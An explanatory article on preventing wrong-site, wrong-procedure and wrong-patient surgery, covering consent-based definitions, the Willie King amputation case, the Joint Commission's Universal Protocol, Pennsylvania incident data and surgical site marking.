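# Surgical time-outs, site marking and checklists against wrong-site and wrong-procedure surgery

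## What counts as a wrong-site, wrong-procedure or wrong-patient operation

Wrong surgery means operating on the wrong part of the body, performing the wrong procedure or operating on the wrong person. The patient undergoes a procedure they never agreed to, and often still needs the one that brought them to hospital. Hospitals try to prevent these errors by having staff compare the patient, the paperwork and the images before the procedure. The surgeon also marks the site on the skin, and the whole team pauses just before the incision to agree on what it is about to do. Many hospitals build this pause, called the time-out, into a longer checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO).

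The Joint Commission, a non-profit body that inspects and accredits more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes, is the main author of these rules in the United States. Its affiliate, the National Quality Forum, keeps a list of serious events in medical care, and more than 30 states and the District of Columbia use all or part of it in their reporting programmes. In January 2026 the two organisations published a revised list of 28 events in *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting*. Wrong surgery is the first event on the list, serious reportable event 1 (SRE 1).

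### Consent as the yardstick

An operation counts as wrong-site, wrong-procedure or wrong-patient if it is "not consistent with the correctly documented informed consent for that patient". A wrong-site operation is performed on a different body part from the one in the consent, or on the right part but at the wrong spot, such as the neighbouring finger, the next vertebra or the tooth beside the bad one. In a wrong-procedure operation, the patient receives a different kind of procedure from the one in the consent.

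The two organisations define wrong-patient and wrong-procedure operations in almost the same words, so their wording alone does not separate the two types of error. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, distinguishes them in its *National Coverage Determination* on the subject, which defines a wrong-patient operation as one that the practitioner meant for somebody else.

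The definition covers only invasive procedures, in which someone enters the body through a cut, a puncture or a natural opening. The operation begins at the moment of entry. It can take place outside an operating room, so a dentist pulling the wrong tooth counts. Drawing blood, placing a drip, inserting a urinary catheter and scanning the wrong patient do not count.

Reviewers compare the operation with the patient's consent because consent makes it permissible to operate, and the patient gave it while awake and able to correct the surgeon. Most patients are unconscious by the time of the incision, so the consent record has to serve in place of their own confirmation. The hospital's operating list is a less reliable standard because it is copied from earlier records, and a wrong entry on it is one way these errors begin. Checking the surgeon's intention would not identify the error, since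 a surgeon who removes the wrong leg usually means to remove that leg. The outcome is also a poor test, because a patient may recover well from surgery on the wrong knee, and that knee might have needed surgery one day anyway.

CMS adopted the same test in January 2009, when it stopped paying for wrong surgery. It reasoned in *Wrong Surgical or Other Invasive Procedure Performed on a Patient* (2009) that a procedure done in error is not a reasonable and necessary treatment for that patient's condition. Doctors objected that the test could deny payment for good care. According to MDedge's *Medicare payment policy excludes wrong-site surgery*, some commenters on the proposal wanted a special appeals process for medically necessary procedures that do not exactly match the consent. CMS replied that the ordinary appeals process would do. The objection has some force, because surgeons sometimes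 have to depart from a plan, but the exceptions for emergencies and for discoveries made during surgery address much of it.

The word "correctly" matters when the consent form itself is wrong. Suppose a patient agrees to surgery on her right knee, but a clerk types "left" on the form and the surgeon opens the left knee. The two organisations do not list this case among their examples, but it is hard to read "correctly documented" as excusing it, because the form does not correctly record what she agreed to. If the surgeon notices the error and opens the right knee, the natural reading is that no wrong-site operation took place, though the hospital would still have to account for the faulty form, which it should have corrected with the patient before she was anaesthetised.

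The guidance directs reviewers to find such cases afterwards by looking for differences between the notes written after the operation and the plan or consent written before it. If the consent form itself was wrong and everyone followed it, those documents may agree perfectly, and somebody has to check the clinic notes, the images or with the patient. Relias Media's *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins* reproduces the original 2003 rules, which addressed this problem, at least on paper, by requiring staff to confirm that the documents agreed with each other and with the patient's expectations.

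Checking an operation against the patient's consent can miss errors made before she consented. If a technician mislabels a scan, the surgeon may recommend removing the healthy kidney, the patient may agree, and every record will match. Her consent was arguably not informed, because the two organisations' definition of informed consent requires that patients be fully informed before they agree. But a reviewer could equally classify the case as a diagnostic error and leave it out of the count.

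In common-law countries, a patient who is operated on without consent can sue for battery or negligence. Battery is an intentional touching without consent, and the patient need not prove injury or poor technique. Negligence requires proof that the surgeon or hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a surgeon had consent to operate on a woman's right ear, but operated on the left after finding it in worse condition while she was under anaesthesia. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that this could be battery even though he had operated skilfully. Courts now mostly reserve battery for procedures to which the patient did not agree at all, and treat a failure to explain risks as negligence. Wrong surgery can fit either claim, and lawyers often plead both.

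### Hard cases

Implanting a lens of the wrong strength during cataract surgery counts under SRE 1, even when the patient, eye and kind of operation are correct. So does implanting an artificial joint of the wrong size. These cases fit the consent test only loosely, because a consent form may well not give the power of a lens. In practice, the reviewer would compare the implant with the surgical plan. Statistics on "wrong surgery" may therefore include wrong implants as well as operations on the wrong knee.

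A nerve block, an injection of local anaesthetic near a nerve to numb a limb, also counts if it is given on the wrong side. An anaesthetist often gives the block before the surgeon begins. It is itself an invasive procedure, so the error counts even if the surgeon then operates on the correct side.

SRE 1 includes wrong procedures that the team corrects while they are under way. The Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Admits Another Mistake* describes a case in Tampa, Florida, in which a doctor tied one of a woman's fallopian tubes during a caesarean delivery, then stopped when a member of staff told him that she had not authorised it. She could still have children, but the case would count as a wrong-procedure operation under today's wording.

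A surgeon may open the abdomen, find unexpected disease such as scar tissue or a growth close to the planned site, and change the plan. The two organisations do not count this as wrong surgery if the risk of a second operation outweighs the benefit of consulting the patient first. They also exclude emergencies that leave no time to obtain consent. In both situations the surgeon knowingly departs from the consent because of facts that nobody had when the patient gave it, whereas wrong surgery is a mix-up. The exception for unexpected disease would not obviously cover a surgeon who finds something interesting in a distant organ and removes it during the same operation.

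Injury to a neighbouring organ is also excluded, as a known complication, if it is a recognised risk against which the team took the standard precautions, someone identified it promptly, and the team treated it in good time. In such cases the surgeon was doing the agreed operation in the agreed place. Removing a bladder by mistake does count. A feeding tube in the lung is also listed as an example that counts, although many clinicians would call a misplaced tube a complication. The wording is "use of" an incorrectly placed tube, which suggests that the decisive failure is starting to feed through it without noticing where it went.

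The two organisations do not count a mark on the wrong leg as wrong-site surgery if someone notices it before the operation starts, though they say it may be a precursor. This exclusion is sensible on its own, but it is hard to reconcile with an instruction in the same guidance to report SRE 1 events even when staff caught the error before it reached the patient. Suppose the team has covered the patient with sterile sheets and exposed the wrong knee, then discovers the mistake in the time-out. The guidance does not make clear whether this is a misplaced mark or a reportable event, so two careful hospitals could classify it differently.

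### Sentinel events, never events and near misses

The National Quality Forum and most surgeons use "near miss" to mean an error that staff catch before it reaches the patient. The Joint Commission's *Comprehensive Accreditation Manual for Hospitals* defines the term more loosely, as an event that caused no harm but posed a risk of it. Under that definition, a wrong-side injection that wore off without consequences might be a near miss, even though the patient received it. The narrower definition is more useful for judging checks because it excludes errors that reached the patient but happened to cause no harm.

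The Joint Commission defines a sentinel event as one that reaches a patient and causes death, severe harm or permanent harm. It also lists certain events that count regardless of outcome, including wrong surgery, so a harmless biopsy of the wrong spot qualifies. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) does not require hospitals to report sentinel events to it, but they must investigate them. A hospital has 45 business days to identify the causes and draw up a plan of correction. It does not lose its accreditation because of the event itself, but it might if it refuses to respond.

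"Never event" is the more popular term. CMS traces it to the National Quality Forum's first list, from 2002, which had 27 events that the Forum considered serious and largely preventable. The term means that such events should never happen, but it is easy to misread as a claim that they don't occur.

The Joint Commission will replace its own list with the Forum's by 1 January 2027, keeping three older items on violence against staff. For surgeons, the main change is the reporting of errors that a team caught in time. Jacobs (2026), in *New Sentinel Event Reporting System Advances Surgical Learning, Practice Improvement*, a column for the American College of Surgeons, defends this as a way to find weak points before anyone is harmed and denies that it is a step towards punishment. The change will probably also make the figures harder to compare. If hospitals begin to report near misses under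 the same heading as completed errors, the total can rise even though patients are no worse off.

### From booking to incision

For example, a surgeon in a clinic examines a woman with a worn right knee, looks at her X-rays, recommends an artificial joint and explains the risks. She agrees and signs a consent form, either then or at a later visit. Someone in an office enters her name, the procedure and the side into the scheduling system, which produces the operating list. Weeks may pass before the operation.

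On the day of surgery, staff admit her and put a band with her name and number on her wrist. A nurse asks who she is and what she has come for, and checks her answers against the records. In the pre-operative area, the anaesthetist assesses her and the surgeon marks the knee. She may also receive a nerve block there. Staff then take her into the operating room, where the anaesthetist puts her to sleep, the team positions her on the table, and a nurse cleans the skin with antiseptic. The team covers her with sterile drapes, leaving an opening over one knee, so nobody can now easily see her face or her other leg. The team then does the time-out, and the surgeon makes the incision.

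An operation normally involves at least four staff. The surgeon operates, often with an assistant or a trainee. The anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and monitors breathing and circulation. A scrub nurse or operating room technician, in sterile gown and gloves, passes the instruments. The circulating nurse stays outside the sterile area, fetches what the others need and keeps the record. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), its rules for hospitals from January 2026, require all these staff to join the time-out, along with anyone else who will take part from the start of the procedure.

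Information about which knee to operate on passes from the surgeon to the form, the scheduler, the list, the ward and the operating room, so the Joint Commission did not rely on a single final check. Its early scheme, reproduced in *Pathologist performed fine needle aspirations & implementation of JCAHO Universal Protocol* (Siddiqui, 2007), included checks at booking, at admission, whenever one caregiver handed responsibility to another, and before the patient left the pre-operative area.

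### Willie King and the making of the rules

On 20 February 1995, Willie King, a 51-year-old man with a circulatory disease caused by diabetes, went into surgery at University Community Hospital in Tampa to have his right leg amputated below the knee. The surgeon, Rolando Sanchez, amputated his left leg instead.

Deseret News' *Florida doctor faces hearing over amputation of wrong leg* reported testimony from the later disciplinary hearing that the operating room blackboard, the printed schedule and the hospital computer all listed the wrong leg. When Sanchez walked in, staff had already sterilised and draped that leg, and because both legs were badly diseased, he could not tell from its appearance that it was the wrong one. A nurse read the patient's file during the operation and began to shake and cry, but by then Sanchez had cut too far through the leg to stop. A surgeon who testified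 for the defence guessed that 90 per cent of his colleagues in Florida would have made the same mistake. The state's lawyer answered that the consent form and the medical history were both in the room, and the defence witness conceded that Sanchez had had the last clear chance to check.

Both sides had a point. The blackboard, the schedule and the computer all matched, but that did not show that they were correct. The consent form was the record to check, and nobody had been assigned to read it aloud before every incision.

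The hospital paid King $900,000 and Sanchez paid him $250,000, according to *Doctor Amputates Again--Wrongly* (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Florida's medical board fined and suspended the surgeon, but treated him more leniently than the hearing officer had proposed. *M.D. who cut off wrong foot is fined, suspended* (Deseret News, 1995) reported that this was partly because King would probably have lost the other leg anyway. That can be relevant to the punishment, but not to whether the operation counts as wrong-site surgery.

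Sanchez's later record includes examples of the other two errors, wrong procedure and wrong patient. In July 1995 the state alleged that he had amputated a woman's toe when she had consented only to the removal of dead tissue from her foot. He told a nursing supervisor that the toe had fallen off. *Barred physician operated on wrong patient* (1998) reports that Florida later revoked his licence after he put a catheter into an 89-year-old woman who could not speak, when he was meant to treat her roommate.

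Within weeks of the King case, the hospital required staff to write "No" in felt pen on any limb that was not to be amputated, and required the surgeon and head nurse to agree on the procedure before the first cut, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A 'No' to Wrong Amputations*. These were local versions of the site mark and the time-out, years before any national rule required either.

The Joint Commission adopted its sentinel event policy in 1996 and warned hospitals about wrong surgery in 1998 and 2001, but it kept receiving reports of such operations. On 9 May 2003 it held a summit with the American Medical Association, the American College of Surgeons and other professional bodies. The participants concluded that wrong surgery was preventable and that a common procedure would help. A three-week public consultation drew more than 3,000 responses, most of them in favour, and in July the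 Joint Commission's board approved the Universal Protocol, which requires verification, site marking and a time-out. In the announcement, carried by Infection Control Today, the Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, said that such operations "simply should never happen". Accredited organisations had to comply from 1 July 2004.

A second summit in 2007 led to a revised version of the Universal Protocol, in force from January 2009, according to the Joint Commission's *Universal Protocol* notice. In 2008, WHO issued its Surgical Safety Checklist, which has 19 items for teams to read out at three pauses. WHO wrote the checklist for hospitals everywhere, and it covers more than the Universal Protocol does, including matters such as infection and blood loss.

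In January 2026 the Joint Commission moved its American hospital rules into a new chapter, the National Performance Goals, which replaced the National Patient Safety Goals. The three steps are now part of the first goal, which is to give the correct patient the correct care at the correct time. Stanton (2025) noted before the chapter took effect that it introduced no new requirements.

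## Checking patient, procedure and site before the operating room

Pre-procedure verification is the first step of the Universal Protocol. Staff do most of it while the patient is awake and can answer questions, so correcting an error found at this stage usually requires only a phone call or a short delay.

The current rule, NPG.01.06.01 in the Joint Commission's National Performance Goals, has two parts. Hospitals must have a process for verifying the correct procedure, patient and site, and must involve the patient where possible. They must also keep a standard list of what has to be available for the procedure, and staff must use it consistently. At a minimum, the list includes:

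- relevant documents, such as the signed consent form, the history and physical (the doctor's record of the patient's medical history and examination), and the nurse's and anaesthetist's assessments
- labelled and properly displayed test results, including X-rays, scans and biopsy reports
- any blood products, implants, devices or special equipment the procedure requires

A separate rule requires staff to identify every patient by at least two personal details, such as a record number and a telephone number. A room number does not count, since patients change rooms. Staff must also label blood and tissue samples in front of the patient, because a swapped sample can lead to surgery on the wrong person weeks later.

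The standard list mainly checks that things are present. A nurse could tick off the consent form and the X-ray without noticing that one is for the left knee and the other for the right. The first part of the rule implies that somebody compares them, but it does not say so explicitly, whereas the 2003 rules did. Hospitals also do not have to record that they used the list for a particular patient, so an inspector may struggle to tell whether they did.

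### How a wrong "left" spreads

The surgeon treating the woman with the worn right knee dictates a clinic note with the correct side, but the clerk who books the operation enters "left". Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, lists ordinary causes of such errors: illegible handwriting, unapproved abbreviations, last-minute changes, booking several cases at once, and working from secondhand information instead of the original document.

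The scheduling system then prints "left" on the operating list. Record-keeping software may copy it into the nurse's form before the nurse has met the patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Doing the "Right" Things to Correct Wrong-Site Surgery* (2007) describes an office that booked a right knee procedure for a patient whose problem was in the right shoulder. By the time staff noticed at admission, the software had already filled in "right knee". In our patient's case, someone might also prepare the consent form from the operating list, and the storeroom might send up an implant for a left knee. By the morning of surgery, one wrong entry has put "left" on four or five items.

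A nurse in the holding area, where patients wait before surgery, finds that the consent form and the implant both match the operating list. All three are based on the same incorrect booking, so to find the error she has to compare one of them with something that did not come from the booking, such as the clinic note, the X-ray or the patient's own account. Comparing the consent form with the list would also work if the surgeon had filled in the form at the clinic, before anyone booked the operation. The value of that check therefore depends on where the hospital gets its consent forms.

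The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Insight into Preventing Wrong-Site Surgery* (2007) describes a case in which an office booked a patient for repair of a hernia in the right groin. The patient pointed to the right side, the consent form and skin mark were for the right, and everyone in the operating room agreed. The surgeon opened the right groin and found no hernia. The team then read the history and physical, and the surgeon repaired the hernia on the left.

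Original records can also be wrong. In a study summarised in the June 2007 Advisory, researchers at a British eye hospital read the notes of 100 randomly chosen patients and found 44 places where someone had swapped left and right, in 32 sets of notes. Staff had corrected only 19 of these errors. None led to wrong surgery, but any of them could have ended up in a booking. Images can be wrong too. One patient arrived with films on which another hospital had reversed the side markers, so the right ankle appeared as the left. The team identified the correct side by taking a new X-ray in the operating room.

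It is hard to say how many errors start before the patient reaches the operating room. Stahel, Mehler and colleagues (2009), in *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*, attribute 20 to 30 per cent of wrong-site and wrong-patient procedures to such errors, including wrong dictation, mislabelled X-rays and confusion between patients with similar names. Their article is an editorial and gives no source for the figure, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

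Corrections also spread less reliably than errors. If the surgeon changes the plan, somebody has to update the list, the consent form and the equipment order, and tell the patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory (2010) reports a case in which a surgeon asked his office to book removal of a left kidney stone, then changed the plan to the right side after a new scan. The patient signed a consent form for the right side but still said "left" in the operating room, and the surgeon operated on the left. He found no stone there and moved to the other side.

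### Why the checks must be independent

Suppose three people check each case before surgery, and each misses 10 per cent of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, out of 1,000 errors the first person misses 100, the second misses 10 of those 100, and the third misses 1 of those 10.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of errors are in a source that all three people consult, such as the operating list. None of them can detect these errors, because each treats the list as the correct answer. All 200 get through, plus about 1 of the other 800:

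0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.2008

So about 20 per cent of errors now go undetected, roughly 200 times as many as before, even though the three people check just as carefully.

A fourth person who checked the same list would make almost no difference. But if the fourth person read the clinic note instead, and also missed 10 per cent of errors, they would catch about 180 of the 200 hidden errors, leaving about 2 per cent of all errors. This assumes that the clinic note is correct.

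Checks can also fail together because people rely on each other. If the second and third checkers skim the file because a colleague has already signed it, and each now misses half the errors that reach them, 25 errors in 1,000 get through instead of 1. These figures are illustrative, and real hospitals will have a mix of both problems.

Adding checks also has a drawback. The June 2007 Advisory acknowledges that repeated checks reduce errors only if people perform them independently, and warns that staff may skip checks they regard as busywork. It cites hospital protocols with up to 20 checks per patient. I expect three checks against different sources to catch more errors than 20 readings of the same list, and staff to have more patience for each check.

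### What Pennsylvania's reports show

Pennsylvania requires hospitals and outpatient surgery centres to report near misses as well as errors that reach patients. Its data are unusually useful here because near misses show what stopped an error. The state uses "wrong-site surgery" to mean all forms of wrong surgery.

In *Getting Surgery Right*, Clarke, Johnston and Finley (2007) analysed all 427 such reports from June 2004 to December 2006. Of these, 253 (59 per cent) were near misses. (Stahel and colleagues give 56 per cent, which does not fit the counts.) In the other 174 cases a procedure was started, and in 83 of those it was completed. About 70 per cent of the reports involved the wrong side. Only about one in three acute care hospitals submitted any reports, which could mean that these errors are rare or that many hospitals did not report them.

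In a follow-up, the state's analysts classified the causes of 155 errors that had reached patients. The December 2007 Advisory distinguishes misinformation, meaning a wrong entry in the records, from misperception, meaning that someone confuses left with right or sees what they expect to see despite correct records. Misinformation alone accounted for 25 cases and misperception alone for 45. The other 85 were mixed or unclear.

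The 155 cases had all got past the checks before surgery. If staff are good at catching wrong bookings at that stage, few will appear among the completed errors, even if wrong bookings are common. The cases are therefore weak evidence that checking documents beforehand addresses the smaller problem.

The analysts found some support for this when they began sending hospitals detailed questions in August 2007. By December they had answers about 16 near misses and 6 completed errors, though not every hospital answered every question:

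| | Near misses | Errors that reached patients |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's office had sent wrong information when booking | 8 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Staff used a checklist to compare the records | all | 4 of 6 |
| The surgeon responded when someone raised a concern | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |

The Advisory called all three differences statistically significant, but this is doubtful for the first two. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 13 per cent that chance would produce a gap as large as the first, and at least 6 per cent for the second. The third gap is much harder to attribute to chance, but it partly results from how the cases were categorised, since a case often becomes a near miss because the surgeon listened.

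The analysts also spent a day at each of six large hospitals, four with repeated wrong surgery and two with no reported cases. They concluded that hospitals that looked for inconsistencies at every opportunity were better at keeping wrong information out of the operating room. One hospital with several errors did no such checks before the day of surgery, and two patients there each had two signed consent forms on file, one for each side. Six hospitals are too few to prove much, and the analysts had selected them by their records, so the analysts may have found what they expected. Still, their conclusion is consistent with the arithmetic above.

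The number of wrong bookings a hospital reported was only weakly related to its number of wrong surgeries. On average, a hospital with 10 more reports of wrong bookings had one more case of wrong surgery, but bookings explained only 5 per cent of the variation between hospitals. A hospital may report many wrong bookings because it is careless about booking or because it is diligent about finding mistakes.

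In *Quarterly Update*, Clarke (2011) reviewed 431 reports of wrong procedures and judged which of 21 recommended practices might have prevented each one. The practice chosen most often, in 72 per cent of cases, was having the surgeon or anaesthetist check the documents and the site mark with the patient beforehand. These judgements were subjective, based on short reports and made by analysts who already recommended the practices, so the percentage shows how often they thought this check might have helped, not how many errors it would prevent.

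Surgeons sometimes object that visiting each patient beforehand delays the operating list. Many of the hospitals the analysts visited in 2007 avoided this delay by having the surgeon see the first two patients before starting the first operation, then the third patient after that operation, and so on.

A second *Quarterly Update* by Clarke (December 2011) used 129 standard forms that hospitals filled in after wrong surgery. The figures below exclude answers of "unknown" and "not applicable".

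| What should have happened before the operating room | Share of cases in which it did not |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's office records were available | 7% |
| The schedule had the correct site | 10% |
| The consent form had the correct procedure and site | 14% |
| Staff asked the patient to state the details | 14% |
| The nurse verified all the information | 17% |
| The surgeon checked the consent form and records | 20% |
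| Both the nurse and the surgeon verified all the information | 31% |

Nobody filled in the same forms for operations that went well, so we cannot tell from the table whether surgeons skip their check more often before an error than before other operations. In 69 per cent of the errors, the hospital believed that both nurse and surgeon had verified everything. Some of those errors must have begun later, in the operating room, where staff can prepare the wrong leg even when the file is correct. In others, staff may have ticked a box for a check they did poorly.

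More recent work suggests that paperwork errors remain common. Taylor and Yonash (2024), in *Risk Factors for Wrong-Site Surgery*, found 1,166 Pennsylvania reports of errors in schedules or consent forms over four years. The schedule alone was wrong in 56 per cent, the consent form alone in 34 per cent, and both in 10 per cent. As in the earlier data, most errors (69 per cent) concerned the side of the body.

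Comparing the two documents should reveal most errors if, as reported, only one of them is wrong in nine cases out of ten. But the share of cases in which both are wrong is probably higher than 10 per cent, because staff are more likely to notice and report an error when the documents differ than when someone has copied the wrong side from one to the other.

In *Wrong-Site Surgery*, Taylor, Quesenberry and Yonash (2026) counted 664 cases of wrong surgery at 237 Pennsylvania facilities between 2015 and 2024. The specialties most often involved were interventional radiology (using live images to guide needles or tubes through the body), pain management and orthopaedics. Many of the radiology and pain procedures take place outside a conventional operating room, so hospitals that concentrate their checks on the surgical holding area may miss a large share of wrong surgeries.

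### What the patient can contribute

Patients prevented 57 errors, more than any other single source listed in *Getting Surgery Right*. Checking the consent form caught 43, and circulating nurses caught 30. This makes sense because patients know which knee hurts without consulting the hospital's records, so they provide an independent check. In one near miss in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory (2013), the consent form, the schedule and the history and physical all wrongly listed the left foot. Comparing the three would have missed the error, but the patient spoke up when a nurse telephoned her before surgery.

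The way staff phrase a question affects how useful the patient's answer is. If a nurse asks "Is it your left knee?", the patient can say yes because she agrees, because she misheard, or because she assumes the nurse knows. Asking "What are we doing today?" requires her to supply the answer, which the nurse can then compare with the documents. During their hospital visits, the Pennsylvania analysts heard a staff member ask, "Before I put you to sleep, we're doing your left ear, right?" This wording encourages the patient to say yes, and "right" could be mistaken for the side.

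A case in the June 2007 Advisory shows how a patient who answers to the wrong name can receive the wrong procedure. A nurse at an outpatient surgery centre called a name in the waiting room, and the wrong woman followed her. A doctor and then a second nurse addressed the woman by that name, and she answered to it. The doctor explained an epidural, an injection near the spinal cord, and obtained her consent with a nurse as witness. After the injection she remarked, "All this to have a tooth out." She was meant to be at the oral surgery practice next door. If anyone had asked her to give her full name and say why she had come, she would very likely have told them. The consent form did not prevent the error because staff had made it out for another patient.

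Little direct evidence shows how many errors open questions prevent. In a September 2011 review, Clarke judged that asking them before surgery might have helped in only 8 of the 431 cases. That count is probably too low, because short incident reports rarely record how a nurse phrased a question. An open question takes at most a few seconds longer, so it is worthwhile even if it prevents few errors.

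The larger difficulty is that patients sometimes name the wrong site. The March 2010 Advisory reviewed 20 procedures on the wrong ureter, the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder. In four, the patient named the wrong side. Several patients had disease on both sides, which can leave a patient unsure which side the surgeon intends to treat. In another case, a patient awaiting surgery on the left knee told the anaesthetist it was the right knee and received a nerve block in the wrong leg.

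Neither the patient's answer nor a majority of matching documents should automatically settle a conflict, since the documents may all be copies of one mistake. The Advisory recommends that the surgeon go back to the original records and images and resolve the conflict before the patient enters the operating room. This check can still fail if the original record is wrong. In one Pennsylvania case, someone apparently switched two patients' biopsy results during dictation, which the patient could not have known, and a surgeon removed a thyroid gland that turned out to have no cancer.

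Some patients cannot take part in these checks, or need help to do so. Sedatives, dementia, severe pain and anxiety make answers less reliable, and a patient without her hearing aids may nod at a question she did not hear. Others defer to staff out of habit. Patients who speak another language may say "yes" only to be polite, so staff need an interpreter who asks open questions and relays the full answers. A parent or other representative can answer for young children and adults who lack capacity. The representative's knowledge is secondhand, but it may still come from outside the hospital's records.

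Repeated questions can also worry patients, who may wonder why nobody seems to know what they are there for. One hospital that the analysts visited in 2007 told patients beforehand that staff would ask the same questions several times on purpose.

Staff should ask these questions before anyone gives the patient a sedative. Clarke's December 2011 update mentions a case in which staff discovered that the consent form was wrong only after sedating the patient. The patient could no longer agree to a corrected form, so the hospital had to cancel the operation.

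## Marking the site on the patient's body

The second step of the Universal Protocol is to mark the surgical site on the skin in ink. Staff can file consent forms, lists and scans under the wrong name or leave them outside the operating room, but the mark stays on the patient. The surgeon initials the site while the patient is awake and can object, and the initials are still visible when the patient is asleep and draped. If the team has exposed the wrong knee, for example, the surgeon can see that the initials are missing.

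The surgeon also has to go to the bedside to make the mark. If the surgeon in the King case had been used to cutting only through his own initials, their absence would have given him a reason to stop.

### What the rule requires

Under the Joint Commission's current rule, NPG.01.06.02, each hospital decides which procedures need a mark. At a minimum, the site must be marked when there is more than one possible location for the procedure and choosing the wrong one would affect quality or safety. A knee operation therefore needs a mark, but a spleen operation may not, because there is only one spleen.

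The marking rule in the original Universal Protocol focused on left and right, multiple structures such as fingers, and levels of the spine. The 2009 revision extended marking to every procedure involving an incision or a puncture through the skin, according to OR Manager. A year later, the Joint Commission clarified that surgeons need not mark a site they cannot choose in advance, according to *Joint Commission updates site-marking procedure* (2010). The current wording is closer to the original.

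The 2009 revision also told staff to mark the site before moving the patient to where the procedure would take place. The current rule requires only that staff mark the site before the procedure and involve the patient if possible. A surgeon who marks an anesthetized patient in the operating room might claim to comply, but would have to explain why the patient could not have been involved before anesthesia.

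A licensed practitioner who is ultimately accountable for the procedure and will be present for it must mark the site. That practitioner may delegate the task to a doctor in training under their supervision, or to an advanced practice nurse or physician assistant who works under a formal agreement with them. The delegate must know the patient and be present at the procedure. Hospital leaders decide in which limited circumstances, if any, to allow delegation.

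The rule does not prescribe a symbol, but the mark must be unambiguous, of the same type throughout the hospital, and at or near the site. It must also remain visible after staff clean the skin and put on the drapes, so a sticker cannot be the only mark. A missing mark is supposed to be a warning, but surgeons learn to ignore it if ink often washes off. Stahel and colleagues warn that some then operate on an unmarked site because they assume the mark was washed away.

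Hospitals need a written alternative to marking for patients who refuse it and for cases where it is impossible or impractical. The rule's examples are the lining of the mouth, teeth, some operations on internal organs, and premature infants, whose skin the ink might tattoo permanently. Refusals seem to be rare among adults. Relias Media's *Effective strategies to comply with Joint Commission's universal protocol* describes a hospital that had marked patients since the mid-1990s without a refusal. The hospital's representative suggested that, if a patient did refuse, the doctors and staff should meet at the bedside to agree on the site and hear the patient's objection.

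### The campaigns before the rule

Orthopaedic surgeons began marking sites systematically about a decade before the Universal Protocol. The Canadian Orthopaedic Association ran a campaign called "Operate Through Your Initials" from 1994 to 1996. The surgeon initialled the site in permanent ink and then cut through or beside the letters.

The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons followed in 1998 with "Sign Your Site", modelled on the Canadian campaign. Its advisory, reproduced in APSF's *Orthopaedic Surgeons Issue Advisory on Wrong-Site Surgery* (1999), asked for a mark that would be "clearly incorrect if transferred onto another body area". Most initials meet this test because wet ink pressed against the other leg prints them backwards, whereas an X looks the same either way. (A surgeon with the initials A.A. would need to add something.)

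In 2001 the North American Spine Society started its "Sign, Mark and X-ray" campaign. The two orthopaedic campaigns had also recommended an X-ray during spinal operations, but the spine society included it in the campaign's name. The society approved the latest version of its checklist in autumn 2024. In *NASS Sign, Mark & X-ray (SMaX) Campaign Tool Update*, Tekmyster and Hwang tell surgeons not to proceed if any check fails, and to consider a second time-out to locate the correct spinal level in riskier cases.

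The evidence for the early campaigns is weak. According to *Chapter 43. Prevention of Misidentifications*, part of an American evidence review from about 2001, wrong-site surgery made up 7 per cent of orthopaedic malpractice settlements in Canada before the campaign, and by March 2001 there were no known claims. The reviewers pointed out that the number of operations and the number of surgeons marking sites were unknown. The claims also did not stay at zero, since Canadian malpractice files include 26 cases from January 2001 to September 2005.

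The same chapter describes a private practice in North Dakota that marked sites in indelible ink and had one wrong-site operation, on a bone in the hand, in 15,987 consecutive cases. There was no comparison group, so this doesn't show whether marking reduced errors. When the Academy surveyed its members a year into its campaign, 77 per cent thought marking was a good idea and 40 per cent said they did it.

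### Who should make the mark

At first, the task force behind the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' campaign said it made no difference whether the patient, a nurse, a trainee or the surgeon marked the site, according to *New campaign targets operative site identification* (1998). By the end of 1999, the Academy was advising surgeons to mark the site with their own initials.

At the 2007 summit, participants pressed the Joint Commission to require the surgeon to mark the site. It declined, and its chief patient safety officer, Peter Angood, explained in Relias Media's *Joint Commission revises universal protocol, clarifies who marks site* that hospitals needed some flexibility to use operating rooms efficiently, train doctors and let members of a group practice cover for each other. The 2009 wording instead required the mark to be made by someone whom the hospital allowed to perform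 the procedure and who would take part in it. AORN (2008), the American association of operating room nurses, noted that this excluded nurses who would not be doing the operation but allowed a chief resident, a senior doctor in training, to make the mark. Later wording added ultimate accountability and specified who could be a delegate.

*Should nurses be allowed to perform the pre-operative surgical site marking* (Schäfli-Thurnherr, Biegger and colleagues, 2017) describes how a hospital in Uster, Switzerland, trained ward nurses to mark patients at admission because surgeons struggled to reach those who arrived on the day of their operation. After a three-month pilot on one ward, the hospital extended the scheme to the whole surgical department in January 2013.

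Nearly two years later, the researchers followed 353 patients for a month. Staff returned forms for 150 of them, and 128 of the forms were complete. These showed that nurses had marked 115 patients correctly, or in two cases had called a surgeon to do it, and had marked the other 13 unnecessarily. Surgeons reported at the time-out that all 353 marks were correct, and the hospital had no wrong-site operation in almost three years.

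That record is weak evidence of safety. At 353 planned operations a month, the department would do fewer than 13,000 in three years. The highest rate the researchers cite is one wrong-site operation in 30,000, so they should have expected less than half a case. Even if nurses' marking had doubled the risk, zero cases would still have been the most likely result.

Clarke (2017), in *Surgeons, sign your site!*, called the Swiss paper "very disturbing". (This is Ted Clarke, of a Colorado malpractice insurer, not the Clarke who analysed Pennsylvania's reports.) He argued that signing makes the surgeon examine the site, shows the patient where the scar will be and gives the family a chance to ask questions. He also argued that a surgeon who delegates the marking gives up personal accountability. He had no data showing that surgeons mark more accurately than nurses, and the Swiss researchers had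 already addressed part of his argument by explaining that their surgeons discussed the operation with each patient in the clinic beforehand.

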